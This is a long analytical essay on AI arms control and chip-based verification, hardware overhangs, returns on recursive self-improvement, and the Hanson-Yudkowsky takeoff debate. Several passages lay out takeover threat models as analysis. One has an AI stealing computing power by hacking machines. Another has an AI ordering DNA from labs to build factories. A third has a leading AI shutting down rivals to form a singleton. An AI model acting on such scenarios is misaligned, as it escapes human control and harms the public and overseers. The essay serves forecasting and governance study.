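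He found the record of arms control less encouraging. He quoted Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped the United States from developing a technology that it wanted and could develop while the agreement lasted. Greenwood found one possible case on the Soviet side, a limit on the number of warheads per missile. Greenwood later considered the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles more significant, but it restricted a particular use of known technology and did not stop new technology. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that a global agreement on AI would meet the same obstacles as nuclear disarmament, and that international institutions could not verify compliance.

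Greenwood's finding is a serious problem for a treaty on AI, which would have to stop the kind of progress that earlier treaties did not restrict. Tomasik countered with the bans on biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers. But those weapons have few civilian uses, and countries could give them up while keeping the science behind them. Tomasik thought the best hope might be a world government, one of the forms that Bostrom's singleton could take, but he did not want to rely on it and called for arms control that could work among existing countries.

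### Can inspectors see the computers?

Shulman and Armstrong's point about verification holds up only in part. They counted computing hardware among the inputs that inspectors would need to watch, but in 2011 nobody knew how much of it advanced AI would need, and a computer for AI research looked like any other. Companies now train the most capable systems on many thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a town. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, these chips resemble enriched uranium because both are essential to the end product and few can get enough of either. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for AI, so an agreement between them would cover most of it.

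Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposed a treaty based on this fact. An international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. Later that year, Scher and three colleagues published a fuller proposal, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition. The coalition would set its limits in numbers of arithmetic operations and check compliance by tracking chips. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the few factories that make them, follow them to registered data centres and then check what the data centres are doing.

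The last step is the hardest, because banned and permitted training runs use the same machines, and Scher acknowledged that it is difficult to tell benign AI work from dangerous work. In a 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Lisa Thiergart wrote that many of the ideal technical tools for verification did not exist yet, but that inspectors with physical access to data centres could often do without them. Such inspections are still intrusive, but much less so than watching every computer in a country, as Shulman and Armstrong had in mind.

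A simple calculation shows the strength and limits of this approach. Suppose a treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run at the limit takes about 290,000 chip-days, or 2,900 chips running for 100 days. A violator who hides only 100 chips would need about eight years. But if researchers find a method that gets the same result with a tenth of the operations, the hidden chips can do it in under ten months, and the treaty has to lower its limit tenfold to have the same effect.

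*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an AI Frontiers article, objects to treaties that rely on chips because AI differs from uranium in three ways. Better algorithms can greatly improve its performance, people can copy the technical knowledge without limit, and a trained model is software that companies often have commercial reasons to spread. The article also mentions that simply adding more computing power may stop producing rapid breakthroughs, in which case chips might no longer be the bottleneck.

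Researchers need chips to find better algorithms too, but perhaps not very many. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of MIRI examined 36 innovations behind two recent language models. He estimated that about half of them would still have been possible if nobody had been allowed more than eight top-end chips. The MIRI proposals therefore restrict research as well as training, which means inspectors would again have to monitor scientists.

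Shulman and Armstrong were wrong about the largest training runs but still seem right about ideas, small clusters and copied models. Their main fear was a covert intelligence explosion. If it needs a huge new data centre, other countries will probably notice in advance. But if it comes from AI systems finding better algorithms on chips their owner has already declared, inspectors could count every chip and find nothing wrong.

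Better inspection could give other countries time to act before a cheating country succeeds, but it would not by itself solve the enforcement problem. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a harsher arrangement called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate alone can expect its rivals to sabotage its AI project. Sabotage replaces the punishment that Shulman and Armstrong thought would come too late. It also depends on rivals noticing the project in time, and a sabotaged state might respond with force.

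### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China, the two countries that would matter most to any such treaty, have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The United States said both sides had accepted the name. China said it valued the American use of the term, but its statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to the Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

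An incident channel is a modest step that fits one part of the 2011 argument well. An accident threatens both countries, so each has a reason to warn the other and can do so without admitting inspectors. The announced measures don't include a limit on training, which would be a much larger step. On the day of the Chinese statement, Trump said the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). The next exchange between the two governments is due by November.

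## Shulman and Sandberg in 2010: spare computing power and sudden leads

In Munich in October 2010, the year before Shulman's abstract with Armstrong, Shulman and Sandberg described a case in which an AI project could pull ahead without buying more chips, because the computers would already be there when somebody finally wrote the right program. Inspectors who count chips can catch a project that has to buy more of them first, but they could miss this one.

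### The hardware argument

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined a popular argument for expecting AI fairly soon. ("Singularity" is their word for the arrival of an intelligence explosion.) They found versions of it in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec, the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff and the novelist Vernor Vinge:

1. Hardware keeps improving exponentially, so within a few decades more processing power than a human brain has will be cheap.
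2. Once it is cheap, programmers will probably need no more than two decades to write software with broadly human-level abilities.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Sandberg summarised the talk in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), using looser dates and adding one more step. He wrote that cheap brain-scale processors might arrive by 2040, human-level AI within 30 years of that, and an intelligence explosion by 2070.

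Moravec was more confident. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he claimed that AI tends to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to its researchers. He predicted that cheap machines would match the brain's processing power in the 2020s.

Sandberg found the forecast about hardware pretty plausible. He found the step from human-level AI to an explosion moderately plausible, since people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. Critics such as Jaron Lanier, Douglas Hofstadter and David Chalmers usually attack the step from hardware to human-level AI. Even with a computer as powerful as a brain, someone would still need to know what program to run on it.

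Even some enthusiasts accepted part of this. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called the hardware necessary but not sufficient. He estimated that the productivity of programmers doubles about every six years and the price-performance of processors about every year. On those figures, hardware improves about 64-fold in the time it takes programmers to become twice as productive.

Grace (2015) described two extreme views. In one, the brain uses simple methods, so someone will match it soon after the hardware is available. In the other, the brain depends on big algorithmic secrets, and replacing them with brute force would take "unimaginable warehouses of hardware". She thought most possibilities lay between these.

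### How much had faster computers helped?

Much of the talk was about whether better hardware had improved AI. Sandberg said the link was weak in many fields but not absent. Faster machines had brought large gains in chess, text processing and computer vision, and had let researchers use bigger datasets, but better software often seemed to allow bigger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not grown nearly as much.

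Sandberg took this as a sign that AI research had serial bottlenecks, steps that have to happen one after another. New algorithms depend on rare insights, and researchers need the results of one experiment before they can plan the next, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't achieve more than a thousand people working for ten.

The billionfold comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on how one measures intelligence. Chess strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent against them. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, shows that the ratings of chess programs rose in nearly a straight line for over 30 years, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings.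 If each doubling adds a similar number of points, progress looks steady rather than explosive, even if hardware accounts for much of it.

Later evidence also suggests a larger role for hardware. Grace's 2013 MIRI report, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from better hardware. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research institute Epoch AI, attributes progress in AI mainly to better software and to larger clusters of faster chips. These two causes are also hard to separate. According to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, some new algorithms seem to show their full value only at very large scale, so researchers with small computers might never have noticed how good they were.

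### Early and gentle, or late and sharp

Shulman and Sandberg did not need to settle which side was right, because they wanted to know what each view implied about the explosion.

If hardware is the limit, programmers already know roughly how to build a human-level AI and are waiting for a computer big enough to run it. The first one would then appear as soon as some project has just enough computing power, perhaps on a leading supercomputer or the future equivalent of Google's servers. The project would have little computing power left for a second copy and would have to wait for more or cheaper chips, so the intelligence explosion would at first grow only about as fast as hardware improves.

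If software is what holds back AI, hardware passes the computing power of the brain and keeps improving while researchers look for the missing ideas. By the time they find those ideas, one copy of the AI needs only a small part of the available computing power, so the project can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Shulman and Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang.

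Chess provides a small example of a hardware overhang. In 1997 IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on LessWrong, the modern program Stockfish plays at the same level on an ordinary personal computer from 1994. People therefore already had the hardware for champion-level chess, but not the program. The post adds that newer methods may need chips with far more memory, so a large stock of old machines is not always useful.

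The size of the overhang depends on how long sufficient hardware is available before the software. In a made-up example, a project's budget in year 0 first buys enough computing power to run one copy of a human-level AI at human speed, but nobody has the software. If the price-performance of computers doubles every two years, the same budget can run 2^(t/2) copies after t years.

| Years until the software arrives | Copies the same budget can run at once |
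|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 |
| 20 | 1,024 |

After ten years, computing power has doubled five times, so the project can run 32 copies. If the program can use the extra power to think faster, the project could instead run one copy at 32 times human speed, which would do a year's thinking in about eleven days. A project that got its software in year 0 would have to wait ten years for chips to become cheap enough to run the same 32 copies.

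Optimists about software should therefore expect an early intelligence explosion that begins gently, while pessimists should expect a late, very sharp one. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth explosion.

Shulman and Sandberg's argument that spare computing power could produce a sudden lead assumes that hardware keeps improving at a steady rate while the software is missing. In their 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Salamon declined to assume that Moore's law would continue. The argument also assumes that the software arrives more or less all at once. Grace found that algorithms mostly improved in small steps, which formed a fairly smooth curve over the years. If the path to human-level AI is like that, earlier and weaker systems will already be using the spare computers, and the last step will bring much less unused computing power into use.

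An early explosion might not be gradual either. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. At that rate, which is much faster than a doubling every two years, a project that could afford one copy of an AI on the first day could afford 32 after about 16 months. The figure includes better software as well as cheaper computing, and it may not hold for an AI that does research.

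### What would the copies be able to do?

In an abstract for the same planned book, Salamon (2011) listed four reasons to expect rapid progress after the first human-level AI, including the high speed of software and the ease of copying it. She wrote that most AI researchers suspected software was the bottleneck, and that if they were right, there might be enough hardware to run the first AI far faster than human thought.

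This is in tension with Sandberg's explanation of why AI had taken so long. If ten thousand people can't do ten years of research in one year, ten thousand copies of an AI may not be able to either. Running one copy faster is better because it shortens chains of thought that have to happen in order, but a fast thinker still has to wait for slow experiments. IEET's *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* reprints seven possible limits on how fast intelligence could amplify itself, which Sandberg had sent to a mailing list. Available hardware is only one of them, and the others include investment, gathering data from the real world, and software complexity.

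So 32 copies may be much less than 32 times as productive as one copy at inventing the next algorithm, but they are nearly 32 times as productive on work that is easy to divide, such as searching a large body of code for security flaws. A project could thus gain a large practical advantage from an overhang even if its research sped up only a little.

### What an overhang does to a race

Sandberg thought a race would be dangerous because a breakthrough after years of disappointment could lead to an intelligence explosion almost immediately. Most societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AI docile, and whoever came first would have a strong advantage and a reason to compromise on safety.

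The argument that Shulman and Armstrong made a year later depended on a lead of a few months growing into a lead of many technological generations. An overhang can start that growth, because it gives the leader a large workforce on the first day, before its AI has improved anything. How far that AI could then improve itself is a separate question, which Yudkowsky took up in 2013.

But an overhang helps any project that has the software, and rivals may soon get it too. Suppose, in the example above, that a rival with ten times the leader's budget gets the same program six months later. The rival can then run about 380 copies, against about 32 for the leader. Unless the leader used its six months without competition to stop the rival or raise far more money, it is now well behind. A lead lasts only if rivals don't get the program, a point on which Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed.

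The leader also has to get the hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines an overhang by how many computers people could switch to running powerful AI as soon as the software exists. Most of these computers would belong to others. A small team could rent some without attracting much notice, but renting or buying a large share of the world's supply would be expensive and visible. An AI could perhaps steal computing power by hacking other people's machines, but the owners would then have a reason to switch them off.

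Better software can partly make up for having fewer chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek, which had limited access to the best chips, used about 2.8 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model. Meta used about 30.8 million, on more powerful chips, for the largest version of Llama 3.1. Epoch AI attributes DeepSeek's strong result to several improvements in its algorithms. A leader that relies on its hardware to stay ahead could lose its advantage if a rival makes similar improvements.

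Sandberg drew his policy ideas from the two cases. If late breakthroughs are the dangerous ones, it might be safer to solve the software problem sooner, while hardware is still scarce. He thought this would probably be very hard, since otherwise somebody would already have done it. He also considered speeding up research on brain emulation so that it might arrive while hardware was still the limit, though a delay in the neuroscience could create an overhang there too. Other options were institutions to limit arms races and even a deliberate slowing of Moore's law, but he doubted that anyone would pay for protection against a breakthrough that looked unlikely.

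The same reasoning creates a problem for the treaties that Shulman wrote about in 2009. A ban on AI research that leaves the chip factories running gives safety researchers more time, but it also builds up an overhang. In the example, ten years of such a ban would let a violator start with 32 copies instead of one. A treaty that also limits chips avoids much of this problem.

### Systems that take more computing to train than to run

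Shulman and Sandberg compared the computing power a project owns with the amount it needs to run an AI, but did not separately count the amount needed to create one. Companies now train AI systems on enormous amounts of text and other data, which takes far more computing power than running a single copy. When training ends, the same computers can run copies of the system.

Eth and Davidson (2025) estimated in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a Forethought report, that a company with enough computing power to train a leading system could probably then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second.

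A rough calculation shows where a number like this comes from. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion words in 100 days. Learning from a word takes about three times as much computing as producing one, so the same computers could have produced 45 trillion words in that time, or about 5.2 million a second. If each copy of the model produces ten words a second, the computers could run about 520,000 copies. The real number would be lower, because chips usually work less efficiently when they produce text than when they train.

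The number of copies a company can run grows as it spends more on training. Under the rule that Eth and Davidson use, a company with a hundred times as much computing power does best to train a model ten times as large on ten times as much data. Each copy then needs ten times as much computing power, so the company can run ten times as many copies. Eth and Davidson expected it to be possible to run many millions of copies within a few years. They thought that by the time AI systems can do all the work of AI research, the systems' total output would probably match that of millions of top human researchers. They estimated that perhaps hundreds of thousands of people now do research on AI software, most of whom don't work on the most advanced systems.

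Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025), in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, estimated a higher figure for a single company. They calculated that OpenAI already had enough hardware to run tens of millions of digital workers, though only for the narrow set of tasks that AI could then do. They called the calculation speculative and back-of-the-envelope.

Both estimates depend heavily on how much thinking an AI needs to match a person. Eth and Davidson warned that the first systems able to automate AI research might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do as much useful work as a person does in one second. If the systems need 2,000 seconds, the 520,000 copies do the work of only 260 people. Eth and Davidson estimated that AI software doubles in efficiency about every six months. At that pace, better software alone would take more than five years to make up a factor of 2,000, unless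 the AI systems sped up the work themselves.

The copies would also need chips for their experiments, so running more copies would leave fewer chips for experiments. The companies also use the same machines to serve paying customers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the limited computing power for experiments as one of the strongest objections to very fast progress, but concludes that there is a good chance it would not slow progress until a late stage.

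Whether this is a hardware overhang depends on the definition. It fits AI Impacts' definition, because enough hardware to run many copies exists when the software does. It does not fit Shulman and Sandberg's 2010 explanation, in which spare capacity builds up because researchers are stuck. A company today can be short of computing power until training ends, then have a very large workforce of AI copies the next day. This undermines the most reassuring part of their argument, that an AI which arrives early, at the limit of what its makers can afford, will have no spare computers to run on.

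It also changes who benefits, because the spare computers belong to the company that trained the system, which doesn't have to buy or steal them. But a rival a few months behind needs a similar data centre to train a similar system, so it will have about as many copies when it finishes. A thief who copies the trained model needs only enough chips to run it.

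## Yudkowsky in 2013: returns on cognitive reinvestment

A project that can run many copies of its AI can use them to improve it. Whether this turns a small lead into a large one depends on how much the copies' work improves the AI, and on whether the improved AI can make similar gains in turn. Yudkowsky called this the problem of returns on cognitive reinvestment, and made it the subject of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. An AI can use its intelligence to find better algorithms, build faster computers or earn money to buy more computers, and each of these gives it more intelligence.

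### Fermi's pile

To explain the problem, Yudkowsky described the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which the physicist Enrico Fermi started on 2 December 1942 in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Fermi's team had built a pile of uranium and graphite bricks. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The number k is how many new neutrons each neutron leads to on average. If k is below 1, the reaction levels off, and if k is above 1, it grows exponentially.

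Each layer of bricks raised k, because a neutron then had more chances to hit an atom before it left the pile. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers, so his team put in rods covered with cadmium, which absorbs neutrons. They then pulled one rod out a few inches at a time, and after each pull the neutron count rose and levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, by which time it had grown about 16,000-fold.

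The pile's k was only 1.0006, and the reaction was slow because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without these delayed neutrons, k would have been 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same 16,000-fold growth would have taken 1.4 seconds.

The speed of growth therefore depends on the length of each cycle as well as on k. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory has a cycle of years, while one that can rewrite its own code may have a cycle of hours. Yudkowsky pointed out that an investment returning 0.1 percent an hour is much better than one returning 100-fold in a year, if the investor can keep reinvesting the gains. Over a year, the hourly investment grows about 6,300-fold.

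He did not claim that AI would behave like uranium. Fermi understood atoms well enough to predict which pull of the control rod would start the reaction, and nobody understood intelligence that well. An AI might also look for ways around whatever was slowing it down, which a reactor doesn't do.

### A fizzle, a slow burn or an explosion

If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for this case is that most hard problems have an enormous number of possible solutions, and researchers find the easy improvements first. An AI that does an amount of work w on itself might therefore gain only the logarithm of w. With base-10 logarithms, 100 units of work would gain it 2. If it adds this gain and does 102 units of work, it gains 2.0086. The next round also gives 2.0086, to four decimal places, so reinvesting the gains achieves almost nothing.

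In Yudkowsky's fizzle scenario, engineers can build an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but a million copies achieve only slightly more than one copy, and people are cheaper to employ than the AIs. Chip makers stop building new factories because faster chips bring in too little extra money, and life goes on mostly as before for centuries.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has behaved like this for decades. People reinvest what they produce and invent, and output grows roughly exponentially. One AI would be a tiny part of an economy of more than seven billion people, so it would get most of its improvements from everybody else's research. As AI systems became cheaper and did more of the work, growth would gradually speed up. Hanson had predicted that the world economy might eventually double every month to every year,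 which would be very disruptive but would leave people some time to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description was fair.

The "intelligence explosion" proper needs a k far above 1 and short cycles. People have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could make the equivalent changes to itself. In this scenario, the AI rewrites its software and buys or steals time on existing computers. By the time it runs out of quick improvements, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make molecules to order, uses the products to build microscopic factories, and then builds much faster computers.

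The example is dated in one respect. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold became very good at predicting protein structures in 2020 without being generally intelligent or setting off an intelligence explosion. A general AI might still do much more with such predictions than biologists have done, but the ability is not by itself a sign that an AI is about to pull away from everyone else.

### What human evolution shows about k

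Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion, and his main evidence was the evolution of the human brain. By his figures, the evolution from *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, to *Homo erectus* took about 3.2 million years, and the evolution from *Homo erectus* to modern humans took another 1.8 million. If each improvement in intelligence had been ten times harder than the last, the second step should have taken far longer than the first.

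Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. This is a modest increase for such a large difference in ability, so greater intelligence does not seem to need exponentially more hardware. To Yudkowsky, the growth also suggested that better "algorithms" had made extra brain tissue more valuable. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, so when more efficient ways of thinking evolved, brains could have shrunk to save energy without losing ability, but they grew instead. Similarly, people may spend more on lighting after lamps become more efficient, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox.

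Evolution improved intelligence without foresight. A mutation that gives its bearers a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population, which takes about 768 generations in a population of 100,000. An engineer can plan several changes together and test them the same day. Yudkowsky therefore thought that if evolution could improve intelligence at a steady pace, a machine that got better at improving itself should improve faster and faster.

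But elapsed time may be a poor measure of how much selection took place. Once hominids competed mainly by outwitting each other, natural selection would have acted more strongly on their brains, so the later 1.8 million years may have included much more selection for intelligence than the earlier 3.2 million. Yudkowsky agreed that this had almost certainly happened, but replied that if each new mutation had brought a much smaller advantage, most would have died out and evolution would have nearly stopped. This is a good reply about advantages in survival and reproduction, but these are not the same as advantages in intelligence. Yudkowsky also admitted that if everybody prefers the cleverest mate, someone who is only slightly cleverer may have many more children.

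A more serious objection is that the biggest gain may have been possible only once. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees haven't, but this took a large population that could pass on knowledge through speech and writing, not a single human brain. If most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees comes from learning to accumulate knowledge, there is no reason to expect the same jump again from a cleverer machine.

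Yudkowsky answered that people may be only just past this threshold. AI systems could make thousands of copies of an Einstein and transfer whole skills between them, which people can't do with speech. But he acknowledged that the first small amount of sharing might be worth more than all later improvements to it. The objection removes much of the reason to think human evolution shows that k is high, though it does not show that k is low. It is also stronger now than in 2013, because today's AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing and so start with most of the benefit of sharing.

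Other historical evidence is mixed. Intel's research spending grew exponentially, but the speed of its chips grew faster. The number of scientific papers published each year doubles about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky doubted that the world had changed more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970. He did not think any one of these cases was enough to predict what AI would do, and he wanted a model of the underlying causes that would fit all of them.

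Yudkowsky did not have such a model, and he did not prove that k would be above 1 or derive a growth rate. His report ends with an open problem and suggests a way to work on it. Each side would write down its assumptions as growth curves and say which curves history had ruled out. Others would then put the curves into a common model and work out how probable each outcome was. Yudkowsky expected such a model to answer a few yes-or-no questions, but not to give dates. He and Shulman worked closely together, yet their median estimates for when AI would arrive were 45 years apart.

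### What a seven-day lead becomes

Yudkowsky described an extreme case in which a rival is only seven days behind when the leader's AI takes off. By the end, that seven-day lead has become a large technological gap, and the leading AI can shut its rivals down or restrict their growth, which results in a singleton.

Yudkowsky described a kind of growth, called hyperbolic, that could produce such a gulf, though he did not calculate the gulf's size. Suppose computers double in speed every 18 months while human engineers work at a constant pace. If the engineers were themselves programs running on these computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and so on, until speed became infinite after 36 months. Yudkowsky did not believe the numbers, since physical limits would stop the process, but he thought research would speed up if researchers could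 use their results to think faster.

A made-up example, which is not Yudkowsky's, shows how much a leader's advantage depends on the shape of the growth curve. Two projects follow the same curve and learn nothing from each other, but one starts seven days after the other. If growth is exponential, the ratio of the leader's level to its rival's is always 2^(7/T), where T is the doubling time in days. If growth is hyperbolic, a project's level is proportional to 1 divided by the time left before the curve would reach infinity. When the leader has t days left, its rival has t + 7, so the ratio is (t + 7)/t. For strongly diminishing returns, the example uses a level proportional to the logarithm of the number of days worked.

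| Growth | Leader's level divided by rival's |
|---|---|
| Exponential, doubling every year | 1.013 |
| Exponential, doubling every seven days | 2 |
| Exponential, doubling every day | 128 |
| Hyperbolic, one year left | 1.02 |
| Hyperbolic, one day left | 8 |
| Hyperbolic, 0.01 day (about 14 minutes) left | 701 |
| Logarithmic, leader's 14th day | 1.36 |
| Logarithmic, leader's 365th day | 1.003 |

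If the doubling time is a year, a project with a week's lead is about 1 percent ahead. With hyperbolic growth, the gap is hardly larger than that for most of the race, then becomes enormous in the last few days. A year before the end, the two projects would look practically level. When returns diminish strongly, the gap closes without the rival doing anything special.

The largest ratio may not last long, because a real project would stop at some limit. If the leader stops with 0.01 day left on the hyperbolic curve, it is still about 100 times ahead six days later, but its rival catches up the next day. As with the gap in weapons that Shulman and Armstrong described, the leader has to use its advantage before the rival's own explosion. The example also leaves out copying, which Hanson thought would keep rivals close together, and does not specify what a project could do at a level 100 times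 as high.

### Can better software keep the process going by itself?

Yudkowsky had no measurements of how much AI could speed up AI research, but researchers now have some. Much of the debate is about a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems keep improving their own algorithms while the number of chips stays the same. Such an explosion would be the quickest way to extend a lead, since it wouldn't require building chip factories.

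Economists describe the feedback with an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1 percent. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply this to the efficiency of AI algorithms. If algorithms that are 1 percent better speed up the discovery of further improvements by less than 1 percent, the growth rate falls and progress fizzles out. At exactly 1 percent, growth is exponential. Above 1 percent, the growth rate keeps rising even if nobody adds researchers or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is a stricter condition than the one Fermi's pile met, because the reaction in a pile with a constant k above 1 grows only exponentially.

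In industries from farming to semiconductors, the elasticity has been well below 1, and firms have needed more and more research to maintain the same rate of progress. Studies of software and AI algorithms, including the one by Eth and Davidson, also find that software progress does not sustain its own acceleration when people do all the research. But if AI systems do the research, better algorithms produce better researchers, which adds a second source of feedback. Eth and Davidson argue that this feedback could overcome the diminishing returns.

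In this invented example, a small difference in how much AI capability speeds up discovery determines whether progress accelerates or slows down. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly speeds up discovery by 0.3 percent and makes AI systems 2 percent more capable. If each 1 percent of added capability speeds up discovery by a further 0.5 percent, the total speedup is 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.3 percent, and progress accelerates. If each 1 percent adds only 0.3 percent, the total is 0.9 percent, and progress slows down.

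A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the feedback in this way. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing in 2024 for work other than final training runs. Suppose a project takes ten days, five for thinking and five for running experiments. Even an AI that thinks infinitely fast can only shorten the project to five days, unless it can also learn from fewer or smaller experiments. In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers can make up for scarce computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

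New algorithms may also need bigger training runs before they are much use. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also increases.

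More money could relieve the shortage, because better AI earns more and its owners can spend the earnings on chips and research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes this feedback. In a simple simulation where software research is fully automated and 5 percent of the work in other sectors is automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But buying chips takes time and competitors can buy them too, so this kind of explosion would be less help to a project that is only a week ahead.

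### Is the acceleration self-sustaining yet?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate how close AI companies are to the threshold by multiplying three numbers. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1.

1. The return to research is about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the research effort behind it have both roughly tripled each year.
2. The response of capability to better algorithms is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. On this estimate, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points.
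3. The last number is how much each extra point adds to research productivity, and nobody has measured it well.

The last number would have to be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the company's researchers would have to be at least 15 percent more productive with the newer model.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues looked at the period since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a coding tool. It was unclear then whether AI made programmers faster at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey about another recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to meet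 the 15 percent threshold.

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably not self-sustaining yet, though it seems to be getting stronger. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true number would be even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over the whole period, and the latest models may add more per point than earlier ones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for Anthropic's 2025 models. In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

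The threshold is at least as uncertain as the 9 percent figure. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which the efficiency of algorithms grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1, the threshold drops to about 7 percent a point, and 9 percent would be enough. In a July 2026 note published by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration (METR, 2026).

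Competitors may not notice when one of them crosses the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a "reproduction number" for AI progress, which compares the strength of the feedback with how quickly further research becomes harder. Above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones in later generations of AI. In this model, the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be very fast while the number stays below 1, for example because researchers are more productive to begin with. Fast progress at one company is therefore poor evidence that its lead is about to grow explosively.

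Cunningham and colleagues expect that AI will speed up some parts of its own development more than others, which could produce a short spurt instead of a lasting explosion. Suppose that training a model involves two steps that each take one unit of computing. If AI cuts the first step to a hundredth of a unit and can't improve the second, the total falls from 2 units to 1.01. A company that gets there a week before its rival is nearly twice as efficient for that week, and then both have to wait for progress on the second step.

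## Hanson against Yudkowsky: does a leader's knowledge leak to rivals?

A week's lead can grow into a huge one only if the rival learns little from the leader. Hanson doubted that any project could keep so much to itself. He expected discoveries to leak, or the leader to sell them, so rivals would stay fairly close behind.

Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this question in blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI republished as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machines could eventually become far more capable than people. They disagreed about whether to expect a local takeoff, which is an intelligence explosion inside one project, or a distributed takeoff, in which many projects share or sell their advances and improve together. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-written AI would jump without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly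 powerful at less than 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

### Hanson's case: many small improvements that spread

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements secret until its costs are low enough for it to take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. Tools do sometimes improve each other in a rapid burst, but he thought such bursts usually ran out quickly. By his count, only three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

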